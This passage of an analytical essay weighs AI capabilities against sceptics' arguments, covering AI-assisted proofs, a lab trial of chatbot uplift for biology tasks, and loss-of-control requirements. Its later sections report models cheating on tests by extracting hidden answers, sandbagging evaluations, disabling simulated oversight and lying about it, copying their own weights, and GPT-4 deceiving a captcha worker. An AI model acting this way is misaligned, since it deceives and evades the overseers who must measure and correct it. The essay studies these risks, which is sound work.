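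Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge then announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value, and released 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent checkers had accepted it, and two tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also published a record of his own checks, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but its rules require publication and a two-year wait before it considers a prize.

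On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which the flow breaks down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported two days later that nobody outside their team had checked it. The position in late November was roughly this:

| Result | Machine check | Human check |
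|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Lean proof passes | Paper differs from the Lean proof and needs review |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Many have Lean proofs, others do not | Mostly still to come |
| Yang–Mills existence | Lean code published | Five physicists matched the code to the problem; written proof withheld |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Several checkers accept it | Statement confirmed; argument not yet understood |
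| Navier–Stokes without a force | Incomplete, as a numerical certificate is missing | None outside the team |

So the Riemann proof is extremely likely to be correct, and the forced Navier–Stokes theorem very likely. Dismissing all the results as company publicity ignores strong evidence, but counting all 722 manuscripts as theorems would also be a mistake. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in October complained that the companies were flooding the field with nearly unreadable papers while keeping other details secret.

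### Is it only recombination?

Lean can show that a proof is correct, but not where the ideas in it came from. A sceptic can therefore accept every certified theorem and still say that the models only recombine what people have written.

The crudest charge is that the model copied the answer. This was true of the ten Erdős problems in 2025. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours of something similar with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge and Buckmaster had been working on related equations, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour about their work. The company denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before publication, but concedes it can't rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products helped to improve its models. However, OpenAI says the two had solved only a simpler problem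 at that point, without viscosity, so a leak might have supplied an idea but not the finished proof.

A milder criticism is that models extend other people's work. The Yang–Mills proof, for example, builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that if there had been ten Balabans, they would have finished the job by the 1990s. The proof does recombine earlier techniques, but so does the work of most human mathematicians. If this counts as replaying accumulated knowledge, we can no longer infer much about what a system can't do from that description.

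The most interesting version is that models can combine existing ideas but can't invent new ones. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis because solving them probably requires new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Nobody knows yet whether Alpöge's proof contains either. Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he has not fully mastered. He admits in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* that the code is "full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary. Until somebody explains the proof, it is not strong evidence either way about whether models can invent new ideas.

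Credit is even harder to assign in biology. According to Reuters, Anthropic said on 23 September that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group gave Claude the central idea, Claude may have been more like a good assistant than a discoverer, though it could still have noticed something the group had missed. Determining what Claude contributed would take a full record of what the researchers told it and what it added. The dispute also shows that training data is not the only possible source of contamination, since the person asking the question can supply the answer.

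### Fields without a checker

These results don't refute LeCun, who makes an exception for mathematics, but they came sooner than many well-informed people expected. Not long before the Riemann proof, Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted one might come in 2050. A group of experienced forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve any further Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

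In their repaired argument, the sceptics claimed that poor learners would get stuck on unfamiliar problems. In mathematics, that claim is now hard to defend for a large team of agents with a proof checker, a big budget and some human direction. It may still be true of a single model working alone, as Astra's score of 2 out of 68 suggests. Attempts to break into computers can also be checked quickly, because they either gain access or fail.

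Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for many years, called the Riemann Hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. *Understanding AI* takes this possibility seriously but also suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proofs don't show which view is right. Medicine and materials science have no equivalent of Lean, so researchers have to test a model's proposed treatment or alloy by experiment. Experiments can take weeks and cost a lot, and models can't repeat them millions of times as they can a line of proof. Much of the work needed to make a biological weapon also depends on such experiments.

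## A laboratory trial of chatbots and biological weapons risk

Governments keep weapons manuals secret even though a manual has no intelligence, because the reader can supply it. This counts against step 3 of the sceptics' argument, the claim that a catastrophe needs intelligence. A language model has absorbed much of the published literature on microbiology, and unlike a manual, it can answer follow-up questions and adapt its answers to what the reader already knows. Even if the sceptics are right that a model holds a great deal of data and understands none of it, the data might still be dangerous.

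The economics writer Noah Smith answered this argument in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). He accepted that chatbots could probably teach terrorists to make weapons of mass destruction, but argued that any correct method they gave must have come from the web, a book or a paper, where a determined search would also find it. Terrorists might get their answers twice as fast, but he thought this would make no difference to humanity's survival. He also hoped they would rely on chatbots, because the chatbots' confident mistakes might lead them to waste their money or blow themselves up.

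Smith in effect claimed that the uplift is close to zero. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the other means they have. If a model is only a faster search engine, people who have a search engine should do about as well without the model, and researchers can test that.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this kind. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it for eight weeks from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they differed somewhat from the general public.

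All 153 participants had four hours of training in using language models. The team then randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

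Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). This difference is not evidence that the models hindered participants, because two more successes in the first group would have raised its rate to 7.8 per cent, above that of the second.

Some results suggested that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It met that standard among people who attended nearly every session, but those people may differ from the dropouts in other ways. The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

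The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, paid for part of the trial, and the companies would probably have welcomed a reassuring answer. However, the researchers registered their main measure in advance and the funders did not control the analysis, so funding bias is unlikely to explain the result.

### What the trial can rule out

The team had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

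To get more out of the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves somewhat less trust than one they had fixed in advance. All the ratios below compare the success rate with models to the success rate without:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
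| All three core tasks, from the raw counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, from the combined analysis | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, from the combined analysis | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The first and third intervals have the same upper end by coincidence. The third means that, if the statistical model is sound, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62. If 20 novices in 100 would manage a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 would manage it with language models from mid-2025. Any number from 15 to 52 is reasonably consistent with the data.

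So the models may have hindered people slightly, made no difference or more than doubled their success. The estimated probability that they helped at all is 85.5 per cent. A tripling is unlikely on this analysis, whereas some people had feared much larger effects. The trial did not find a large uplift, but it would be wrong to say that it found none.

The interval applies only to novices given eight weeks and to the models available that summer. It also estimates an average effect, and a catastrophe might need only one exceptional person. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that the models helped unusually well, based on participants' reasoning ability and experience with biology and AI, and found none. They could check this only for the cell-growing task because too few people succeeded at the harder ones.

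The results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast for all three core tasks was 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent.

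The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After they learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. That seems a sensible change after one trial of novices. If a future trial found that 25 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of people without them, the forecasters' median estimate would be 0.7 per cent.

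### Why the written tests pointed the other way

Much of the alarm before the trial came from written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and its partners released in 2025. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes it as 322 difficult questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Experts averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. By May 2026, the latest models were scoring 55 to 61 per cent.

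The expert score of 22 per cent is low partly because each question lists between four and ten statements, and respondents must select all the true ones. With five statements, a person who judges each correctly 74 per cent of the time gets the whole question right 22 per cent of the time, if the judgements are independent. By the same calculation, o3's 43.8 per cent corresponds to about 85 per cent per statement. The model was still clearly better than the experts, but by less than the difference in scores suggests.

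Testing a model alone does not measure uplift, which is how much the model helps a person. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, therefore gave written and programming tasks to novices with and without models. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The models dated from about the same time as those in the laboratory trial.

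The study was small, with ten people doing the written tasks and 47 doing the programming. Even so, its interval begins just above the end of the laboratory trial's, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The two studies probably measured different things. A novice could succeed in the written study by passing on the model's answer, while a novice in the laboratory had to notice that the cells looked unhealthy, describe the problem, recognise a bad answer and do the work by hand. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching somebody do them.

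Many people also struggled to get help from the models. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, novices with models scored only 28 per cent. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots might not have helped much.

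### When the advice was wrong

Many readers of the trial concluded that the main obstacle was tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis published by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in November 2026, makes this less convincing. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task.

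Participants first had to work out which pieces of DNA would fit together, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis found that 56 people with models had requested the right pieces but only 12 had made the right products, which suggested that the other 44 lacked practical skill. The reanalysis found that many of those 44 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 people who requested any materials used a wrong combination, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong technique. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41 per cent) did.

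Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible to tell whether those who chose the wrong pieces would have succeeded at the practical work with the right ones. But bad advice seems to have been a substantial part of the problem. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

This gives step 3 some support. The models did best at explaining how to grow cells, a routine procedure that many published sources describe. They did badly when they had to work out how unfamiliar pieces fitted together. So the models of mid-2025, which knew a lot but reasoned unreliably, were of limited use to a novice.

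That limit is unlikely to last, because developers have since worked hardest on improving reasoning. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make the mistakes the team identified and cope better with badly written questions. This is plausible and fairly easy to check on the same task, but it doesn't show how many more novices would succeed.

### What is known about the models of 2026

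Anthropic sorts its models by two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and added that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

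These statements are compatible. A well-resourced group already has some experts and equipment, so a model could save it a lot of time without being good enough to replace its best people. The trial of novices is also compatible with the June statement. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with a university grounding in biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* also argues that the risk depends on whom the tools help most.

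Outsiders do not seem to have confirmed either of Anthropic's judgements about biology. The research organisation METR tested Mythos 5 before its release, but Anthropic reports that METR agreed with it about the model's ability to do AI research. Some other outside evidence is worrying but doesn't measure uplift. In SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), the Stanford microbiologist David Relman recalls that a chatbot gave him ideas for an attack that he hadn't thought to ask about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm.

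Anthropic has since moved away from Smith's 2023 argument, at least for its newest models. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the company said in June that Mythos-class models can give guidance beyond what people can usually find online. A developer may exaggerate this ability to make its product sound powerful, or play it down to avoid regulation. Without outside tests, it is hard to know how much to discount the claim.

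There appears to be no published laboratory trial with models from 2026. Developers publish results from written tests of new models, but these are no substitute for a laboratory trial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives a model's results on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test and cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

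The gap exists partly because trials are slow. A member of the Active Site team, writing for METR (2026), says that the trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and that AI companies released four leading models while it was under way. It cost $1.9 million, which is small by industry standards, and the author thinks a shortage of skilled staff is the bigger obstacle. He wants a new trial about every six months. He also wants trials with teams of experts, which would be harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to define.

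When Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters about a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, the median prediction was that 7 per cent of people with models would complete the core tasks. The forecasters had just learned that their earlier predictions were much too high, which may have made them cautious. They also didn't have the November reanalysis, which gave evidence that much of the failure came from mistakes that newer models might avoid.

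### Production and delivery

A sceptic can accept all this and say that knowledge was never the main obstacle, because anyone who wants to cause an epidemic must also produce the pathogen and release it effectively. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes much more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Experts quoted by SFist also say that an attack would require significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

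The trial partly supports them. Even with a stocked laboratory and as many attempts as they liked, about 94 per cent of the novices failed to complete the core tasks. Real attackers would also have to obtain the materials and equipment, set up the laboratory and join the steps into one process, none of which the participants had to do. Neither the trial nor the written tests measured whether models would help with delivery. Delivery is probably a greater obstacle for a weapon that does not spread from person to person than for one that does.

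SecureBio's scientists think people overestimate the practical barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. People can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years to develop. They claim that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills.

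The trial gives this view some support too. Its designers had expected the cell-growing task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants without models managed it in eight weeks. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, so basic skills were evidently not enough for most of them. The trial also doesn't show how many would have succeeded in a year, which a determined attacker might well have.

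Smith has since changed his mind about the danger. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, written in early 2026, he still thinks he was right about the models of early 2023, which could only talk to people. He says he failed to foresee that language models would write software and act as agents. His greatest fear is now AI-assisted bioterrorism, and he imagines a terrorist who gets around a model's safeguards, has it design viruses and uses it to take over automated laboratories that can make them.

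In Noahpinion, Noah Smith cites the Virology Capabilities Test as evidence, though the trial suggests that such scores overstated how much models could help a novice in 2025. He answers the sceptics' practical objection with a scenario in which machines do the laboratory work instead of the novice. This would require laboratories that could do the whole job with hardly any people present. Smith says he is no expert in biology and doesn't know whether this is possible.

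## How long models can work alone

Loss of control requires a more capable model than misuse does, so the sceptics' claim that current models are not intelligent enough should be most convincing here. Researchers have tested many of the abilities an escaped model would need, but mostly one at a time.

### What loss of control would require

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied whether AI could cause human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the three-person team, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they did not ask whether an AI would try to. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

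The hypothesis held up best for nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. Pandemics were harder to rule out as a cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but secretly producing much more powerful greenhouse gases on an enormous scale might.

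Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt that goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. According to The Sociable's summary, the report found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to and gave it enough access and authority. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* adds that the finding on nuclear weapons depends on today's strict safeguards, and could change if militaries made AI part of the chain of decisions.

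This supports the sceptics on extinction, but a lasting loss of control is also a catastrophe, and it doesn't require killing people quickly. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes this point in reply to Vermeer. An AI that had permanently taken control could use people to run its power stations and take as long as it liked to carry out its plans. The reply is right that RAND's fourth requirement isn't needed at the start, but it assumes the AI has already taken control, which is the difficult part.

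The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, systems must have the necessary capabilities and tend to use them against people's wishes, and people must deploy the systems where they can do harm. The report concluded that current systems showed early signs of the capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

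*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeated this judgement in August, but it cites the February report as its source, so it adds little independent evidence. It also points out that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system, which would then not need to escape.

In September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, the United Nations' scientific panel published an assessment that sounds quite different, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). In it, the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that all three conditions had come together in a real system. The assessments differ partly because they define loss of control differently. The panel uses the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, even if they later recover control,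 so a local failure lasting a few days can count. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take stopping one incident as evidence that people could reliably stop the next.

Combining RAND's requirements with the capabilities in the February report gives five things to check:

1. Working alone on a long plan and getting past obstacles.
2. Recognising tests and hiding from oversight.
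3. Copying itself to other computers and surviving attempts to shut it down.
4. Persuading people to help.
5. Controlling physical systems, and eventually running them without people.

The list leaves out the inclination to cause harm, since the sceptics' argument is about ability.

### LeCun's argument that errors accumulate

LeCun has a mathematical reason to doubt that language models can do the first of these. He gave it in his 2024 Harvard slides and in his interview with Lex Fridman. A model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance of taking the answer off course. If that chance is e, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

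(1 − e)^n

The same calculation applies to moves in the Tower of Hanoi and to the steps of an agent's plan. With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, the probability of completing 100 steps without an error is about 37 per cent. LeCun thought this problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error and that errors are independent, as LeCun acknowledged to Fridman. It also assumes that a mistake is final. This is reasonable for a student who has to hand in an exam without rereading it. But an agent that runs a program and sees an error message can change the program, so many of its mistakes only delay it.

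If an agent makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its steps but repairs nine in ten of those mistakes before they do lasting damage, its effective error rate is 0.1 per cent per step. Its probability of getting through 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent, but at 1,000 steps it is back to 37 per cent. Correcting mistakes can therefore make an agent reliable for ten times as long, though the chance of a fatal mistake still accumulates. LeCun's formula correctly describes unrecovered errors, but it gives no reason to expect any particular limit, because the error rate e can keep falling. Experiments are needed to measure how far it has fallen.

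The argument applies more strongly to an escaped system than to a programmer's assistant. An assistant can try again after writing a program that fails, but an escaped system that draws attention to itself may not get a second chance, because the people it was hiding from would know to look for it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has the best-known measure of how long a task models can complete. It works roughly as follows.

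METR assembles a large set of tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, that a program can score. Some take a person seconds and others take many hours. METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they need, though it has to estimate the time for some of the longest tasks. A model attempts each task as an agent, usually several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.

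Models tend to succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this pattern, of the form

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log2(h/t)))

where p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs, and b controls how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. If h is one hour and b is 0.6, the model should complete 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks. The 80 per cent horizon, read from the same curve, is about 12 minutes.

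A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the work would take a person, not how long a model can run unattended. The model may finish much sooner. Running for a long time is also easy in itself, since an agent can repeat the same steps for days without making progress. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for about 88 hours, but people redirected them along the way.

The main results are:

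| Model | Release or test | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures for GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 come from the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*. In March, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the corrected figure for Opus 4.5 could be as low as 256 minutes.

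The statistical uncertainty is larger than the correction. METR's first estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon, on the older set of tasks, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An interval this wide makes it hard to compare two models of similar strength, but it matters much less when comparing Opus 4.5 with GPT-4, because even the bottom of the interval is about 30 times GPT-4's horizon.

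METR had too few hard tasks to measure Mythos Preview's time horizon precisely. Estimating a 50 per cent horizon requires many tasks that the model often fails, and few of METR's tasks took people longer than 16 hours. Estimates above 16 hours depend heavily on a handful of tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. METR therefore regards them as unreliable, and "at least 16 hours" is best read as a lower bound.

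Even so, the increase from 3.5 minutes is at least 274-fold in about three years, which means an average doubling time of at most four and a half months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gave seven months as the average doubling time since 2019. LeCun's formula fits this growth only if the rate of unrecovered errors fell as sharply, which he had given no reason to expect.

### Why 80 per cent is so much harder than 50

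A 50 per cent success rate is too low for people to trust an assistant, and too low for an escaped system to rely on. At 80 per cent success, METR puts Mythos Preview's time horizon at only 3 hours 6 minutes.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of such results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It is LeCun's formula with time in place of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance. With a 50 per cent horizon of h, the probability of success on a task of length t is

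p = 2^(−t/h)

Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80 per cent horizon of h × log2(1/0.8), or about 0.32h, where h is the 50 per cent horizon. The 99 per cent horizon is about h/69, which is 14 minutes for a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post, gives METR's early results for two OpenAI models, which make it possible to compare Ord's prediction with more than one measurement:

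| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

METR later raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon to 214 minutes. All three models are less reliable on shorter tasks than Ord's model predicts from their 50 per cent horizons. If Mythos Preview failed at a constant rate, its 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes would imply a 50 per cent horizon of about 9 hours 40 minutes. Its 50 per cent horizon was at least 16 hours, so its failure rate per hour seems to fall as tasks get longer.

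One explanation is that difficulty depends on more than length, so a model may fail a short task that includes something it cannot do and finish a long one made up entirely of things it does well. Another is that a model that gets past the early difficulties can recover from most later ones. METR's results don't show how much each explanation contributes. Part of the pattern may also come from the curve METR chose to fit, since both horizons are calculated from it.

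The choice between Ord's model and METR's curve matters a lot for long tasks. If Mythos Preview's horizon is exactly 16 hours, Ord's model gives it about a 1 per cent chance of completing a task that would take a person 100 hours. METR's curve, fitted to the 50 and 80 per cent values, gives it about 18 per cent. Both figures are extrapolations, so success rates on tasks lasting hours are not enough to show that models can't manage a plan lasting weeks.

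### Newer results and messier work

The measurements have become harder to interpret since then. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. Sol exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent program. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

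Sol's horizon is much shorter if METR counts these attempts as failures than if it counts them as successes. Neither choice is entirely satisfactory, because a model that steals an answer hasn't shown that it could do the work, but it has shown that it can find a weakness in the system meant to constrain it. That ability is relevant to the second item on the list.

In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks relevant to AI research. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR had access to the model for ten business days and called its evaluation preliminary. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and OpenAI had to approve the post about Sol, so neither account is fully independent.

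METR's latest update appeared on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

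This is some of the best recent evidence for the sceptics. It fits the pattern in mathematics, where models do very well as long as a program can check each step. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that METR's chart misleads people about what AI can do in practice. Tests favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them, and real work is messier. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that show far shorter horizons for real tasks. At 80 per cent success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

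Naam is probably right that METR's horizons overstate how long a model can work on an ordinary job. His evidence about growth is less clear, because employees may give better models harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down the measured horizon even as the models improved. He also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says has not published anything as detailed.

METR's tasks resemble only some of the work that loss of control would involve. Breaking into a server is similar, because the agent finds out quickly whether it has succeeded. Staying hidden for months is different, because the agent can't tell that its pursuers have noticed it until they act, and it has to guess what they know and what they will do next.

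### Can a model copy itself?

A system that exists only on one company's computers is easy to switch off. If it could copy itself elsewhere, buy or steal computing power, and set up the copies to do the same, people would have to find every copy to shut the system down.

Testers have looked for the component skills since 2023. The Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of, tested whether GPT-4 could replicate autonomously and gather resources. OpenAI reported that the model was "probably not yet capable of autonomously doing so" (quoted in Häggström, 2023, *AI risk as a global environmental problem*).

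The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success rates on its tests of these skills had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. It still thought models were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions, where they must combine the skills while companies check their customers' identities and look for unusual activity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concluded that models could not reliably complete some of the key steps.

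The same report describes a laboratory study in which a model copied files it treated as its own code and weights to new servers. Results like this may explain why the heads of two safety organisations, quoted in El Cronista's *UN*, said in September that models had already demonstrated self-replication. They are right if they mean that a model can copy itself when it has access to the files and somewhere to put them. That is much easier than getting both against its developer's wishes and then avoiding shutdown.

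The Institute's figures describe models from 2025, so its judgement may be out of date. A 60 per cent success rate on separate skills is also less reassuring if the system can try many times. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But attempts by copies of the same model are not independent, because the copies share weaknesses. One clumsy failure could also warn every defender. It is therefore hard to say whether making many attempts would do more to help an escaping system or to expose it.

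### Hiding and persuading

The evidence on whether models can evade oversight is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models given a goal to achieve "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The report adds that such models usually fail in basic ways or get caught.

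That is only partly reassuring, since researchers can't count the cases they miss. If a model can recognise a test and underperform on purpose, the other results in this section may also be too low. There is no sign that this has affected METR's time horizons much, and Sol cheated in an attempt to score higher. Still, the possibility means that a low score doesn't prove a model lacks an ability.

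A language model without a body could persuade people to act for it. Häggström makes this point in response to the objection that language models only write text. In one of his examples, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs.

Keeping many helpers loyal or deceived for months is much harder than getting one stranger to do a small favour, because helpers can change their minds, talk to each other or go to the police. Bengio told AFP he worries that agents may learn to form bonds with individuals and persuade them to act against the common interest (*‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, The Straits Times). He treats AI that can act in the physical world without people's help as a longer-term prospect.

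### Which capabilities are present

For the best models of late 2026, the evidence suggests the following:

| Capability | Judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long work on checkable software tasks | Present | Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours |
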